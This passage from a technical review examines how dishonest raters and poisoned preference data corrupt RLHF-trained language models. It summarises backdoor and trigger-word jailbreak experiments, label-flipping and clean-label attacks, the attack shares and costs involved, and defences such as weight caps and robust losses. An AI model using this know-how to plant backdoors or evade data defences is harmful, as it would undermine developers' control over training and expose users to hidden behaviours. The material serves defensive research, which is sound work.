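Regret per round therefore approaches zero over time, whereas under equal weights or a median it may never do so. But the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. For five raters and 100 rounds, it limits regret to 0.27 per round, while always answering "50%" would produce an error of 0.25. The limit falls below 0.03 only after more than 8,000 weekly rounds, or about 155 years (own calculation). This is a worst-case limit, and regret per round fell in the paper's simulations, which used randomly generated preferences.

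The method depends on the developer learning from customers which answer was better in every comparison. The developer could train on that information directly and might not need the raters. Customers' choices are also ratings, and a dishonest person with many accounts could falsify them.

The proof that raters gain most by being honest rests on two further assumptions. Hao and Duan assume that raters expect customers to share their preferences. A rater who likes blunt answers but knows that customers like gentle ones would gain more weight by predicting the customers' choice, so the developer would learn a forecast instead of the rater's own taste (own derivation). They also assume that raters want as much total weight as possible. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* objects that people care about how the model finally behaves. A rater with that aim can safely exaggerate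 in the last round, when there is no later weight to lose.

The difference in aims also explains why Hao and Duan call the median untruthful. Each of their raters wants to have the median report, so they try to match the others. In the example of Conitzer and colleagues, the rater wants the result to be close to their own view and has no reason to lie when the median is used.

### Paying raters when nobody knows the answer

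Many comparisons have no later outcome to check a rater's report against, so peer prediction uses other people's reports instead. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) traces the idea to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser in 2005. Paying people only for agreement would tempt those with unusual opinions to hide them, so the payment rule has to be more subtle.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed one for pairwise comparisons. When a rater compares A with B, the developer asks two other people to compare a third answer, C, with each of them. If the rater chooses A, the payment is:

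- 2 if the others say that A beats C and C beats B;
- −2 if they say that B beats C and C beats A;
- 0 otherwise.

Suppose the true scores of A, C and B are 1, 0 and −1, and the other raters are honest. A rater then earns 0.92 on average by choosing A and loses the same amount by choosing B (own calculation). Raters don't have to know the right answer, because a rater who prefers A to B should expect C to do better against B than against A.

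The researchers proved that a rater earns the most by being honest if everyone else is honest. Raters can't earn more by all switching to another strategy, although they earn the same if they all reverse every answer. The researchers tested the payment on the sushi preferences of 249 people. With the real preferences, over 75% of people received a positive average payment, compared with about half when all the answers were random. To avoid large differences in taste, the researchers had chosen women aged 30 to 49 who mostly grew up in the same parts of Japan and took their time answering.

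The payment can fail when people disagree along group lines. Someone who values new features in a phone might earn more by lying if both other raters value reliability. The payment also requires overlapping comparisons, so a developer may have to collect up to six times as many.

### Raters who want something other than pay

*Buying Private Data without Verification* notes that earlier research on peer prediction considered only people who gain nothing from the result computed from their reports. Strategic raters do gain from it, so they will lie whenever a change in the model is worth more to them than the lost pay. Since one label usually changes a model very little, a small payment may be enough to keep an ordinary rater honest. Weighting labels by metadata increases the payment needed. Under the scaled loss, a false "much better" has three times the effect of a false "slightly better",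 but Chen, Feng and Yu's payment does not depend on the grade, so the developer would have to triple it to deter the stronger lie equally well (own derivation).

For malicious raters, the lost pay is the cost of the attack. Suppose the squared rule pays up to one dollar per label, and an attacker claims to be certain that an answer is better when they think the chance is 30%. Each false label costs them 49 cents in expected pay. The 800 false labels needed in the earlier medical example would cost the attacker $392, and the developer would still pay them about $240 (own calculation).

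Peer prediction can reward a coordinated attack. With the scores used above, honest raters would earn an average of 0.33 per comparison across the three pairs, because their choices vary at random. Colluding raters who judge one another and always report the same false ranking would earn 0.67 (own calculation). Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, designed rewards for cases where some or all raters collude, but those raters are self-interested and respond to money. Chen, Feng and Yu state that their model leaves out people who set out to distort the rankings.

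Hao and Duan's weights restrain a malicious rater, because lying reduces later influence as well as accuracy, but they do so slowly. The rater who had 3.4 times the others' weight after 50 rounds could then be as wrong as possible on every comparison for 13 rounds before losing that advantage (own calculation). A median with fixed weights limits the effect of each report even if the rater doesn't care about pay or reputation, as long as dishonest raters hold less than half of the weight.

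## What have experiments with poisoned preference data found?

Malicious raters who accept lower pay still have to submit enough false labels to change the model. Since 2023, researchers have measured how many that takes by corrupting part of a preference dataset and training models on the result. They report shares from 0.5% to 50% of the data. Much of that variation comes from differences in the simulated attacker's goal and in where the researchers looked for an effect.

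In many of these experiments, researchers plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or topic. They usually measure the success rate, the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the finished model behaves as the attacker wanted.

### The first experiments

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr studied a rater who both writes prompts and judges answers. The rater adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better, hoping that the finished model will obey any harmful request containing that word. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering randomly chosen examples in Anthropic's public harmlessness data and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

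Corrupting the reward model took very little. The table gives the share of test pairs on which the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher:

| Poisoned share of the data | Prompts without the secret word | Prompts with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5% | 75% | 43% |
| 1% | 75% | 42% |
| 3% | 74% | 38% |
| 5% | 74% | 28% |
| 10% | 74% | 27% |

The smallest attack used 212 examples. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall at any share of poisoned data, so a standard test would miss the backdoor.

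The language model was much harder to corrupt. In both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the examples were poisoned. In two variants, 3% was enough: when the reinforcement learning made two passes over the prompts instead of one, and when all the poisoned examples concerned a single topic. The single-topic backdoor worked poorly on harmful requests about other topics.

Rando and Tramèr called RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack. They suggest that the training already has to tolerate many contradictory labels because honest raters disagree so often. The attacker also cannot label the new answers the language model writes during reinforcement learning, because the reward model scores those.

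The main attack in *RLHFPoison* made a model's answers longer without using a secret word. Wang and colleagues chose 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to flip, then trained LLaMA-7B, an older model with 7 billion parameters. Its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. When they instead flipped labels at random among the pairs where the shorter answer had won, the average rose only to 74. The share of harmful answers rose from 7% without an attack to 10% with chosen flips and 14% with random ones. When only 1% of the labels were flipped, choosing them carefully gave no clear advantage.

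The reward model in this experiment changed less than the language model did. It scored the longer answer higher on 42% of test pairs before the attack and on 50% after it. A developer using that measure to check the poisoned reward model would have found no length bias, yet the finished language model wrote answers 36% longer (own calculation).

Other work from this period varied what the attacker could do. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner and colleagues let the attacker inject complete preference pairs, including the answers. Fu and colleagues built *PoisonBench* (2024) to compare how vulnerable different models are to poisoned preference data. Junlin Wu and colleagues used only flipped labels and designed attacks for attackers who know the model and for those who don't. According to *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, experiments by Wu and colleagues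 and by Wang and colleagues show that existing defences give limited protection.

### From false preferences to false behaviour

Later experiments confirm that the training method matters a great deal. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested similarly poisoned data with two kinds of training, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. They added a trigger phrase to randomly chosen prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness data and flipped the preference labels for those prompts. They counted how often the trained model complied with harmful test questions containing the phrase.

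Under direct preference optimization (DPO), poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs produced a 92.8% attack success rate on the smallest model, and poisoning 2% produced a 100% rate. When training used a separate reward model followed by reinforcement learning, poisoning even 5% of the preference data had almost no effect.

The second result changed when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the data for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier step that teaches a model to follow instructions. With 2% of the refusals in that data and 5% of the preference pairs poisoned, the backdoor appeared in the larger models but not the smallest. Neither attack worked alone. Preference training on clean data had suppressed the backdoor from fine-tuning without removing it, and poisoned preferences brought it back.

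Rando and Tramèr may have succeeded at 5% because they also left their poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. They state that the attack works even when that data is clean, but Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that it is then much weaker. A rater who can change only the preference labels is limited to this weaker attack.

Under DPO, the effects of the two attacks added up. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 100%, slightly better than poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone. Sanderson and colleagues treat these as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. 0.5% of the 4,500 refusals is about 23 examples, while 0.5% of the preference data would be roughly 210 pairs, judging by Rando and Tramèr's counts for the same source. The combined attack therefore used about 190 fewer poisoned examples (own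 calculation).

A model can also learn a false preference without acting on it very often. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the attacker supplied pairs where the winning answer criticised AI and the losing one gave similar information without the criticism. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and these pairs made up 10% of the DPO training data. On new prompts about AI, the share of negative answers rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

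Both models had nevertheless learned to prefer the winning answers in the poisoned pairs. After training, Pythia gave the winning answer a higher probability than the losing one in 98.7% of pairs, up from 6.5%. For Qwen, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that DPO only compares the two answers with each other. If the critical answer goes from ten times less likely than the other to ten times more likely, the preference has reversed, but the model may still nearly always write something else. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the target text directly. In the same paper's main experiments, which used other tasks and models, attacks on supervised fine-tuning succeeded 82% to 100% of the time with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned.

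The Pythia and Qwen results come from a single run per configuration, so the gap between them may partly be chance. Their contrast with the 100% success that Sanderson and colleagues reached at 2% poisoning is too large to attribute to chance. Sanderson and colleagues used a fixed phrase as the trigger, which is easier to recognise than a topic. Their attack also only had to make the model comply instead of refusing, whereas the attack on Pythia and Qwen had to make the model add an unrequested opinion.

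### One user with a vote button

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) has less power than the attacker in any of these studies. The attacker is an ordinary chatbot user who can write prompts and vote on the replies, but cannot edit the replies or the training data. The user writes prompts that lead the model to state a falsehood in some of its replies, then votes for those replies.

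The researchers simulated the resulting records for Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it mostly with KTO, a method that learns from separate positive and negative votes instead of comparisons. In the main experiments, the attacker cast 200 of the 2,000 votes, which one person could do in a few days.

On multiple-choice questions, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% after it, depending on how the attacker wrote the prompts. For a piece of false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

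When the model had to write its own answers, the attack usually failed. Invented facts and false news did not appear in its answers even when the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 votes. When the attacker supplied half of 10,000 votes, 16% of the answers contained the falsehood. Insecure code was an exception, as the model wrote the vulnerable pattern in 60% of its solutions with the original 200 votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned.

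The invented-animal attack was much weaker with DPO than with KTO. After DPO training, the false claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free answers, compared with 51% to 65% after KTO training on the same data. The paper nevertheless describes the results as comparable.

Hillel and colleagues' most worrying result for a large company is that, with 100 false votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. They conclude that success depends much more on the number of false votes than on their share. The ordinary votes came from a general dataset, so very few can have concerned the same piece of news. The attacker held 1% of all the votes but nearly all the votes on that subject, so more feedback on unrelated subjects would not have corrected the error.

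Theory gives the opposite result for an attacker who wants to push a model towards a chosen overall behaviour. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, in which the number of false pairs such an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The two findings are compatible, because changing everything the model does requires outweighing honest labels everywhere.

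### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who can see the whole dataset might need fewer false labels than one who flips labels at random. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* examines how many fewer such an attacker would need to make the reward model give particular scores.

When a reward model is fitted by logistic regression on fixed features, the best fit depends on the labels only through one total per feature. That total is the feature's value in the first answer minus its value in the second, summed over all pairs in which the rater preferred the first answer. Any two sets of labels with the same totals therefore produce the same reward model.

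If length is the only feature, flipping the label on one pair whose answers differ by 100 words changes the total as much as flipping ten pairs whose answers differ by 10 words, provided all the flips shift the total in the same direction (own example). When labels far outnumber features, many sets of labels give the same totals, and standard optimisation software can search for the set that needs the fewest flips. Metadata weights would make this search more useful to an attacker, because each label is multiplied by its weight in the totals (own derivation).

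The researchers tested this on real language models by taking the attack from *RLHFPoison*, which flips 5% of the labels, and reducing the number of flips. They trained three models with DPO on two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF with about 74,000 pairs and HH-RLHF with about 161,000. The last two columns show how much longer the answers became, compared with a model trained on clean data:

| Dataset and model | Reduction in flips | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, reduced attack |
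|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 30% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 20% | 163% | 127% |

The method reduces the number of flips only modestly, from 5% of the labels to between 3.5% and 4.6%. On the larger dataset, the answers were also shorter than under the original attack, and for Phi-3.5-mini the effect halved with 30% fewer flips. An attacker might do as well by flipping fewer labels in the original way. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 pairs, the method didn't reduce the number of flips at all because the models' features outnumbered the training labels.

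*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies a simplified form of DPO in which the features are fixed. Flipping a label changes the gradient of the total loss by the same amount at every stage of training. That amount is β, a constant the developer chooses, times the difference in features between the two answers. The attacker therefore looks for a small set of flips whose changes add up to the one that leads to the desired model.

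The researchers tried two search methods on data from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. With 50 labels, both found exactly the seven flips needed. The model trained on the flipped labels ended up about 19 times closer to the attacker's target than to the model trained on clean labels. A larger test used 401 labels and ten flips. In both tests, the researchers had created the target by flipping those labels, so they knew a solution existed. For an arbitrary target, there may be no solution, and determining whether one exists is computationally hard in general.

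The same framework guarantees developers a minimum number of flips that an attacker needs. Since no arrow is longer than 2β, that minimum is the length of the target arrow divided by 2β. Metadata weights weaken this guarantee. If labels can have a weight of 3, the longest arrow is 6β and the guaranteed minimum falls to a third of its unweighted value (own derivation).

The benefit of choosing which examples to poison varies between experiments. Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning the examples in which one answer was most clearly more harmful than the other. The reward model made fewer mistakes than with random poisoning when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, but more at 3%. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that backdoors in Llama 3 8B succeeded between 3% and 80% of the time, depending on which examples were picked from the same pool, with the number of poisoned examples held fixed. Rando and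 Tramèr ranked examples one at a time, whereas *Pick Your Poison* searches for sets that work well together. Its search beat the best methods based on influence functions by 30 percentage points on average. That work concerns backdoor fine-tuning in general, so the results might differ for preference labels.

Experiments with random labels estimate an ordinary contractor's influence on a reward model fairly well, but they can badly underestimate the influence of an insider who can search the whole dataset.

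### Poison with correct labels

An attacker who supplies the material for comparison may not need false labels. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, attacked models that answer questions about images. They altered the images very slightly and left the questions, answers and labels correct. A person shown an altered picture of a green traffic light would still agree that "green" was the better answer. But Jian and Yang designed the alterations to make a model trained on these pictures call red lights green.

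With 2% of the pairs altered in this way, Qwen3-VL-2B identified 98% of red lights as green in new, unaltered pictures. Flipping the labels on the same share of pairs raised this to 98.5%. On a task about the colour of cars, with 5% of the data poisoned, the success rate was 66.5% for altered images and 64.0% for flipped labels. Random alterations of the same size had almost no effect on either task.

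Weighting feedback by agreement or reliability would not protect against this attack, because honest raters would confirm every label (own inference). The attacker must contribute images and have a copy of the model before training, so the threat comes more from data suppliers than from raters.

### Why the required shares differ so widely

The most important difference between these attacks is probably how much honest data contradicts them. No honest rater uses the secret trigger word, and hardly any votes concern an invented animal, so an attacker with such a narrow target mainly has to supply enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. But when an attacker tries to make all answers longer, honest labels throughout the dataset contradict the attack.

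An attack's success also depends on who writes the answers. A rater who only flips labels is limited to the answers provided, which may not show the desired behaviour. When Hillel and colleagues put their claims about the invented animal straight into the training data, the model chose them in 97% of multiple-choice questions, compared with at most 65% when the attacker had to get the model to generate the same kind of claim. But control over the answers doesn't guarantee success, as the 7% for Qwen2.5-7B shows.

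Researchers also measure the effects of poisoning at different stages, and results from one kind of test are a poor guide to results from another. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, an attack appeared to need only a tenth as much poisoned data when they tested the reward model instead of the finished language model. In *RLHFPoison*, however, the reward model looked less affected than the language model. The form of the test matters too, because multiple-choice questions reveal small changes in probability that may never show up in free writing.

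The share of flipped labels understates the share that dishonest raters would have to supply. If honest raters prefer the shorter answer half the time, a rater who always picks the longer one contradicts them on only half the pairs. Dishonest raters would therefore have to supply 10% of all labels to flip 5% of them (own calculation).

### What the results would imply for weighted labels

None of these experiments gave labels different weights according to stated strength, response time, agreement or reliability. The effective share gives a rough idea of what such weights might do. If an attack needs a share s of ordinary, equally weighted labels, then with a weight ratio of A it should need

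ε = s / (s + A(1 − s)).

An attack that needs 5% of unweighted labels would then need about 1.7% at a weight ratio of 3. In Rando and Tramèr's data, that is about 730 examples instead of 2,100. The table applies the formula to three of the results above. Only the column for A = 1 comes from experiments, and the rest is a projection (own calculation):

| Outcome | A = 1 | A = 1.7 | A = 3 | A = 10 | A = 50 |
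|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model misled by a secret word | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.17% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Backdoor in a model trained with DPO | 2% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Backdoor after reward model and reinforcement learning | 5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The projection may exaggerate the danger. In the loss, one label with a weight of 3 equals three copies of that label, but three different false labels would train the model on three different prompts. That variety probably helps a backdoor spread to new requests, and increasing a label's weight doesn't provide it. This matters most in the extreme columns, such as the one for a weight ratio of 50, where the projected attack on the reward model would consist of about four examples.

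Reinforcement learning adds a second obstacle. Rando and Tramèr used the same prompts for the reward model and for the reinforcement learning that followed, and they think the poisoned prompts helped the language model discover that harmful answers earned a high score. Weighting labels by metadata changes the reward model's training but adds no poisoned prompts to the reinforcement learning. With 1.7% of the data poisoned, the trigger would appear there only about a third as often as with 5%, however heavily the labels were weighted.

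Giving poisoned labels more weight may also add little to their effect. Doubling the poisoned share of the data from 0.5% to 1% hardly changed the accuracy of Rando and Tramèr's reward model. Developers also commonly cap the size of each training update, which would reduce the influence of a very heavily weighted label.

The attacker might not obtain the weight. If a scheme detected the false labels and gave them half the average honest weight, the attacker would need 9.5% of the labels instead of 5% (own calculation). But an attacker who knew the weighting formula could arrange for the most useful false labels to get the heaviest weights, and might then need fewer labels than the table suggests.

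Three training runs would test the projection: one with 5% false labels at normal weight, one with 1.7% at three times the weight, and one with 1.7% at normal weight. If the second model behaved like the first, extra weight would help an attacker as much as extra labels. If it behaved like the third, the weights would matter much less than the effective share implies.

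## Which defences limit the damage, and what do they cost?

The simplest way to keep dishonest raters from gaining too much influence is to set a maximum weight. The formula for reversing a single pair, ε = m / (m + A), shows how low that maximum has to be. Solved for the weight ratio, it becomes

A = m(1 − ε) / ε,

where m is the honest margin. If 5% of the labels are dishonest, a pair on which 70% of honest raters agree keeps its order as long as A stays below 7.6. A pair with a 55% majority needs A below 1.9 (own calculation). A cap tight enough to protect close pairs leaves little room for weighting at all.

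### Caps on single labels

A cap lowers honest weights as well as dishonest ones. In the response-time example with a boundary of 1.25, honest labels have an average weight of 0.83. Suppose the developer knows the boundary and caps every weight at 2.5, three times that average. The cap then affects about 9% of honest labels and lowers the honest average by 15%. A dishonest rater who always reaches the cap has a weight ratio of 3.5, whereas without a cap, a rater who always clicks after one second has a ratio of 29 (own calculation).

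The cap also biases the estimate, because any true preference stronger than 2.5, such as 4, counts as 2.5 at most (own derivation). This partly defeats the estimator's purpose, which was to give people with strong preferences their proper influence.

Dishonest raters can still shift settings that the method estimates from all the labels together. In the earlier example, 1% of very fast answers pushed the estimated boundary down to 0.54 and the average honest weight down to about 0.05. A false label with its weight capped at 2.5 would then count about 50 times as much as the average honest label. To prevent this, the developer would have to estimate the boundary from trusted raters first.

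Survey statisticians have long faced this trade-off because they give extra weight to people from groups that rarely answer. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) sets a maximum weight of 10 and warns that trimming weights introduces bias. According to *Prevalence and trend estimation from observational data with highly variable post-stratification weights* (2016), a lower cap increases bias and reduces variance.

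### Limits on each rater

Capping the weight of each label doesn't limit raters who submit many labels. A developer can instead give each rater the same total weight, divided among that person's labels. Dishonest raters' share of the weight then equals their share of the raters, regardless of their metadata or how many labels they submit. In the earlier example, the 2 raters out of 100 who held 22% of the weight would hold 2%.

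If every rater has the same total weight, a person's only label counts as much as all 500 labels from a busy colleague, so an attacker gains by opening many accounts and using each one once. Capping each rater's total weight avoids this because it scales down only the raters who exceed the cap.

Either way, the attacker can choose which labels to emphasise. Under NVIDIA's scaled loss, a rater with 200 labels could grade 20 false ones "much better" and 180 true ones "slightly better". If the developer scales each rater's weights to average 1, A is also 1. But each lie has a weight of 2.5, and the lies make up a quarter of the rater's total weight instead of a tenth (own calculation).

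Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, studied a stricter limit for votes on very many items. They require that removing one voter never changes any item's score by more than a chosen amount L, so F malicious voters can move a score by at most F × L. The mean and the median both fail this test, because one malicious voter decides an item's score if no honest voter has scored it.

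One of their replacements is a median with a pull towards zero. It picks the score z that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − voter's score|.

With L = 0.1, a lone voter who enters 1,000 moves an item's score from 0 to 0.1. But honest voters also move the score slowly. If everyone rates an item at 3, its score reaches 3 only after 30 votes (own calculation).

Their other replacement returns the ordinary average once enough people have voted. On a scale from −3 to 3, if one person can move the result by at most L = 0.1, this is guaranteed from 240 voters per item. With five raters per pair, the same guarantee would require L = 4.8, which would let one person move the result across most of the scale (own calculation). Preference datasets have far too few labels per pair for this kind of protection.

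Reward models learn from many pairs at once, so it makes more sense to limit a rater's effect on the whole model. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives a minimum price for one such limit. Under user-level differential privacy, adding or removing everything one person contributed may hardly change the probability of any resulting model. With n raters, m labels from each, d features and a privacy parameter p, the worst-case error is at least of the order of

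d / √(nm) + √d / (p n √m).

Only the second term depends on p, and a smaller p means a stricter limit. With 227 raters, 10 features and p = 1, that term adds about 2% to the first (own calculation, ignoring constants). This is a lower bound, so the figure for an actual method may be higher.

### Using only the order of a rater's signals

ResponseRank sets no numerical weights. It ranks response times within groups of labels from the same rater, so A stays at about 1. The method clearly improved the reward model when it used agreement, but not when it used response times.

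The rater still controls the order of response times. Suppose the reward model favours the right answer by 3 points on one pair and is undecided on another. A dishonest rater slowly chooses the right answer on the first pair and quickly chooses the wrong one on the second. The false label has a pull of 0.95, compared with 0.50 under the ordinary loss. The true label weakens the model's correct judgement on the first pair, narrowing the gap with a pull of 0.86, because the method trains the slower label to have the smaller gap (own calculation).

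Kaufmann and colleagues mention that smaller groups sometimes cope better with noisy signals. Smaller groups also limit this attack. At the start of training, the slower label in a group of two pulls towards the rater's choice with a strength of 0.17, whereas the slowest in a group of ten pulls against it with a strength of 1.02 (own calculation).

### What the limits cost in precision

Unequal weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. The usual measure of this loss is

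effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

*Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) describes it as a way to express how many data points a weighted regression meaningfully uses. If all the weights are equal, the formula returns the number of labels. With 100 labels of weight 1 and one of weight 50, it returns 8.7. The table applies it to schemes discussed above (own calculation, with honest raters only):

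| Weighting scheme | Effective sample size, as a share of all labels |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's scaled loss, with the estimated grades for HelpSteer2 | 84% |
| Response-time weights without a cap | 32% |
| Response-time weights capped at 2.5 | 42% |
| Equal totals, with 90 raters giving 10 labels each and 10 giving 500 each | 19% |
| The same raters, each limited to the weight of 100 ordinary labels | 56% |

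In this case, giving every rater the same total weight nearly discards the 5,000 labels from the busiest raters. The milder limit keeps more of their work but allows one busy rater 5.3% of the weight, compared with 1% under equal totals and 8.5% with no limit.

Kish's formula for effective sample size assumes that weights are unrelated to the outcome, as *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for survey weights, explains. If more accurate labels get higher weights, a weighted estimate can be more precise than an unweighted one despite its smaller effective sample size.

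Suppose 10% of honest ratings have an error variance of 1 and the other 90% have a variance of 25. The most precise average weights each rating by one over its variance, so the accurate ones count 25 times as much as the rest. The table compares this with equal weights and with a compromise (own calculation):

| | Equal weights | Weights of 5 and 1 | Weights of 25 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings needed for the same precision | 3.1 times as many | 1.7 times as many | Fewest |
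| Effective sample size | 100% | 58% | 18% |
| Weight ratio of a rater who always gets the top weight | 1 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Dishonest share that would hold half the weight | 50% | 22% | 12% |

The weights that give the most precise estimates rely heavily on the few ratings that look accurate. This works when confidence, timing or track record reflects a rater's real accuracy, but it also gives dishonest raters more reason to fake those signals. A developer who expects attackers should weight ratings more equally and accept some loss of precision.

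The effective sample size alone cannot reveal an attack. If 25 of 100 labels are false and each has a weight of 3, while the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 75. That looks healthy, although the false labels hold half the total weight (own calculation).

### Honest minorities

Caps and per-rater totals don't depend on which answer a rater chose. Defences that reduce the weight of unusual labels do, so they can suppress honest disagreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that variation between labels is often structured and not just noise.

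Suppose 70 of 100 honest raters prefer a blunt answer and 30 prefer a gentle one. If the developer drops the ten labels that fit the model worst, all ten come from the minority. The vote becomes 70 to 20, and the fitted reward gap between the answers grows from 0.85 to 1.25 (own calculation). If the 30 raters who chose the gentle answer were attackers, the data would be the same, so no formula based on these votes alone could remove attackers but keep an honest minority.

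Consistency checks also cannot show whether raters interpret a criterion the same way. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive", yet each can be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters changed many majority verdicts on harm. They suggest interviewing raters and comparing how different groups use the criteria, which takes far more work than computing a weight.

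### Losses that ignore unlikely labels

Under the ordinary loss, a label has more influence the more strongly it contradicts the model, up to a limit of 1. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) designed Hölder-DPO to make the influence of such a label fall to zero instead, a property known in statistics as redescending. They proved that DPO and four of its variants lack this property.

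If p is the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice, the paper's training formula gives each label a pull of 6p²(1 − p)² at the default setting. For a false label, this means (own derivation):

| Model's gap in favour of the right answer | Pull under the ordinary loss | Pull under Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.0003 |

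The pull is the same if p and 1 − p are swapped. True and false labels on a pair therefore pull equally hard, and an honest correction has almost no effect when the model is confident and wrong. The larger group of raters also overrides the smaller one completely. If raters split 70 to 30 on a pair, the ordinary loss settles at a gap of 0.85, while this loss keeps widening the gap, as it would even for a 51 to 49 split (own derivation). In a real network, other pairs and limited training time would restrain this widening.

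The theory assumes that the correct model would give flipped labels almost no probability. This is reasonable for mistakes on obvious pairs, but it leaves out pairs that are hard to judge.

In tests with randomly flipped labels, Hölder-DPO did better than the alternatives. When 40% of the labels in a multilingual dataset were flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with it had a win rate of 63%, judged by GPT-4, compared with 58% for DPO. The method also estimates what share of the labels are wrong. In a test with film reviews, it was accurate up to a true share of 20%, but it estimated 24% when the true share was 40%. A stricter setting raised that estimate to 41%, but the share of flagged labels that were really flipped fell from 93% to 83%.

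The method estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's original preference data were wrong. Removing them improved every training method tested, and plain DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the full data. But the researchers found that the removed examples were often harmful requests to which both answers gave information, and it is hard to call either choice on such a pair a mistake.

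### Learning a weight for each label

In October 2026, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) proposed a method that estimates a weight for every label during training, in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO). It models the probability of the recorded choice as

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p).

When w = 1, this is ordinary DPO. When w = 0.5, the label carries no information, and when w = 0, it counts as a vote for the other answer. The method alternates between training the language model and updating the weights. Labels that match the model's preferences, or contradict them only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1.

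RW-DPO measures disagreement by dividing each score gap by a robust estimate of how widely the gaps vary. In the language-model experiments, a label's weight starts to fall when the model scores the answer the rater rejected higher by more than 0.85 of these units. After the first update, the weight is 0.91 at one unit, 0.66 at two and 0.60 at three. It cannot fall below 0.57 (own calculation), so with these settings the method weakens suspicious labels but never reverses them.

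Luo and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, after flipping some labels at random. The table shows how often a separate reward model preferred the result to a model trained with DPO on clean labels, with ties counted as half:

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
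| rDPO, given the true share of flips | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and its closest rival, PLC-DPO, held up well as the share of flipped labels rose, even though they failed to identify most of the flips. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only 30% to 31% of the flipped labels, and of 11% to 13% of the correct ones. With 20 flips among 100 labels, it would reduce the weight of about 6 flipped labels and 10 correct ones (own calculation). RW-DPO needs a reasonably well-trained model before it can assess the labels, and its advantage over clean-label DPO appeared only in the second pass through the data.

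Random flips are an easier test than a coordinated attack. In simulations, Luo and colleagues also tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angle between the fitted and true directions of preference, where zero is perfect, was 0.59 with DPO and 0.57 with RW-DPO, compared with 0.15 when training on correct labels. RW-DPO reduced other errors more, but raters who all favour the same irrelevant feature would still skew its results.

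A secret trigger word would probably defeat both RW-DPO and Hölder-DPO. Because no honest label contradicts the false ones on prompts containing the word, the model would learn to predict the false labels and treat them as reliable (own inference).

### Why close calls escape detection

Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such method can do with one label per pair. Suppose the true score gap d is known and the label is equally likely to be honest or flipped. The best possible test then misjudges it with a probability of

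1 / (1 + e^|d|).

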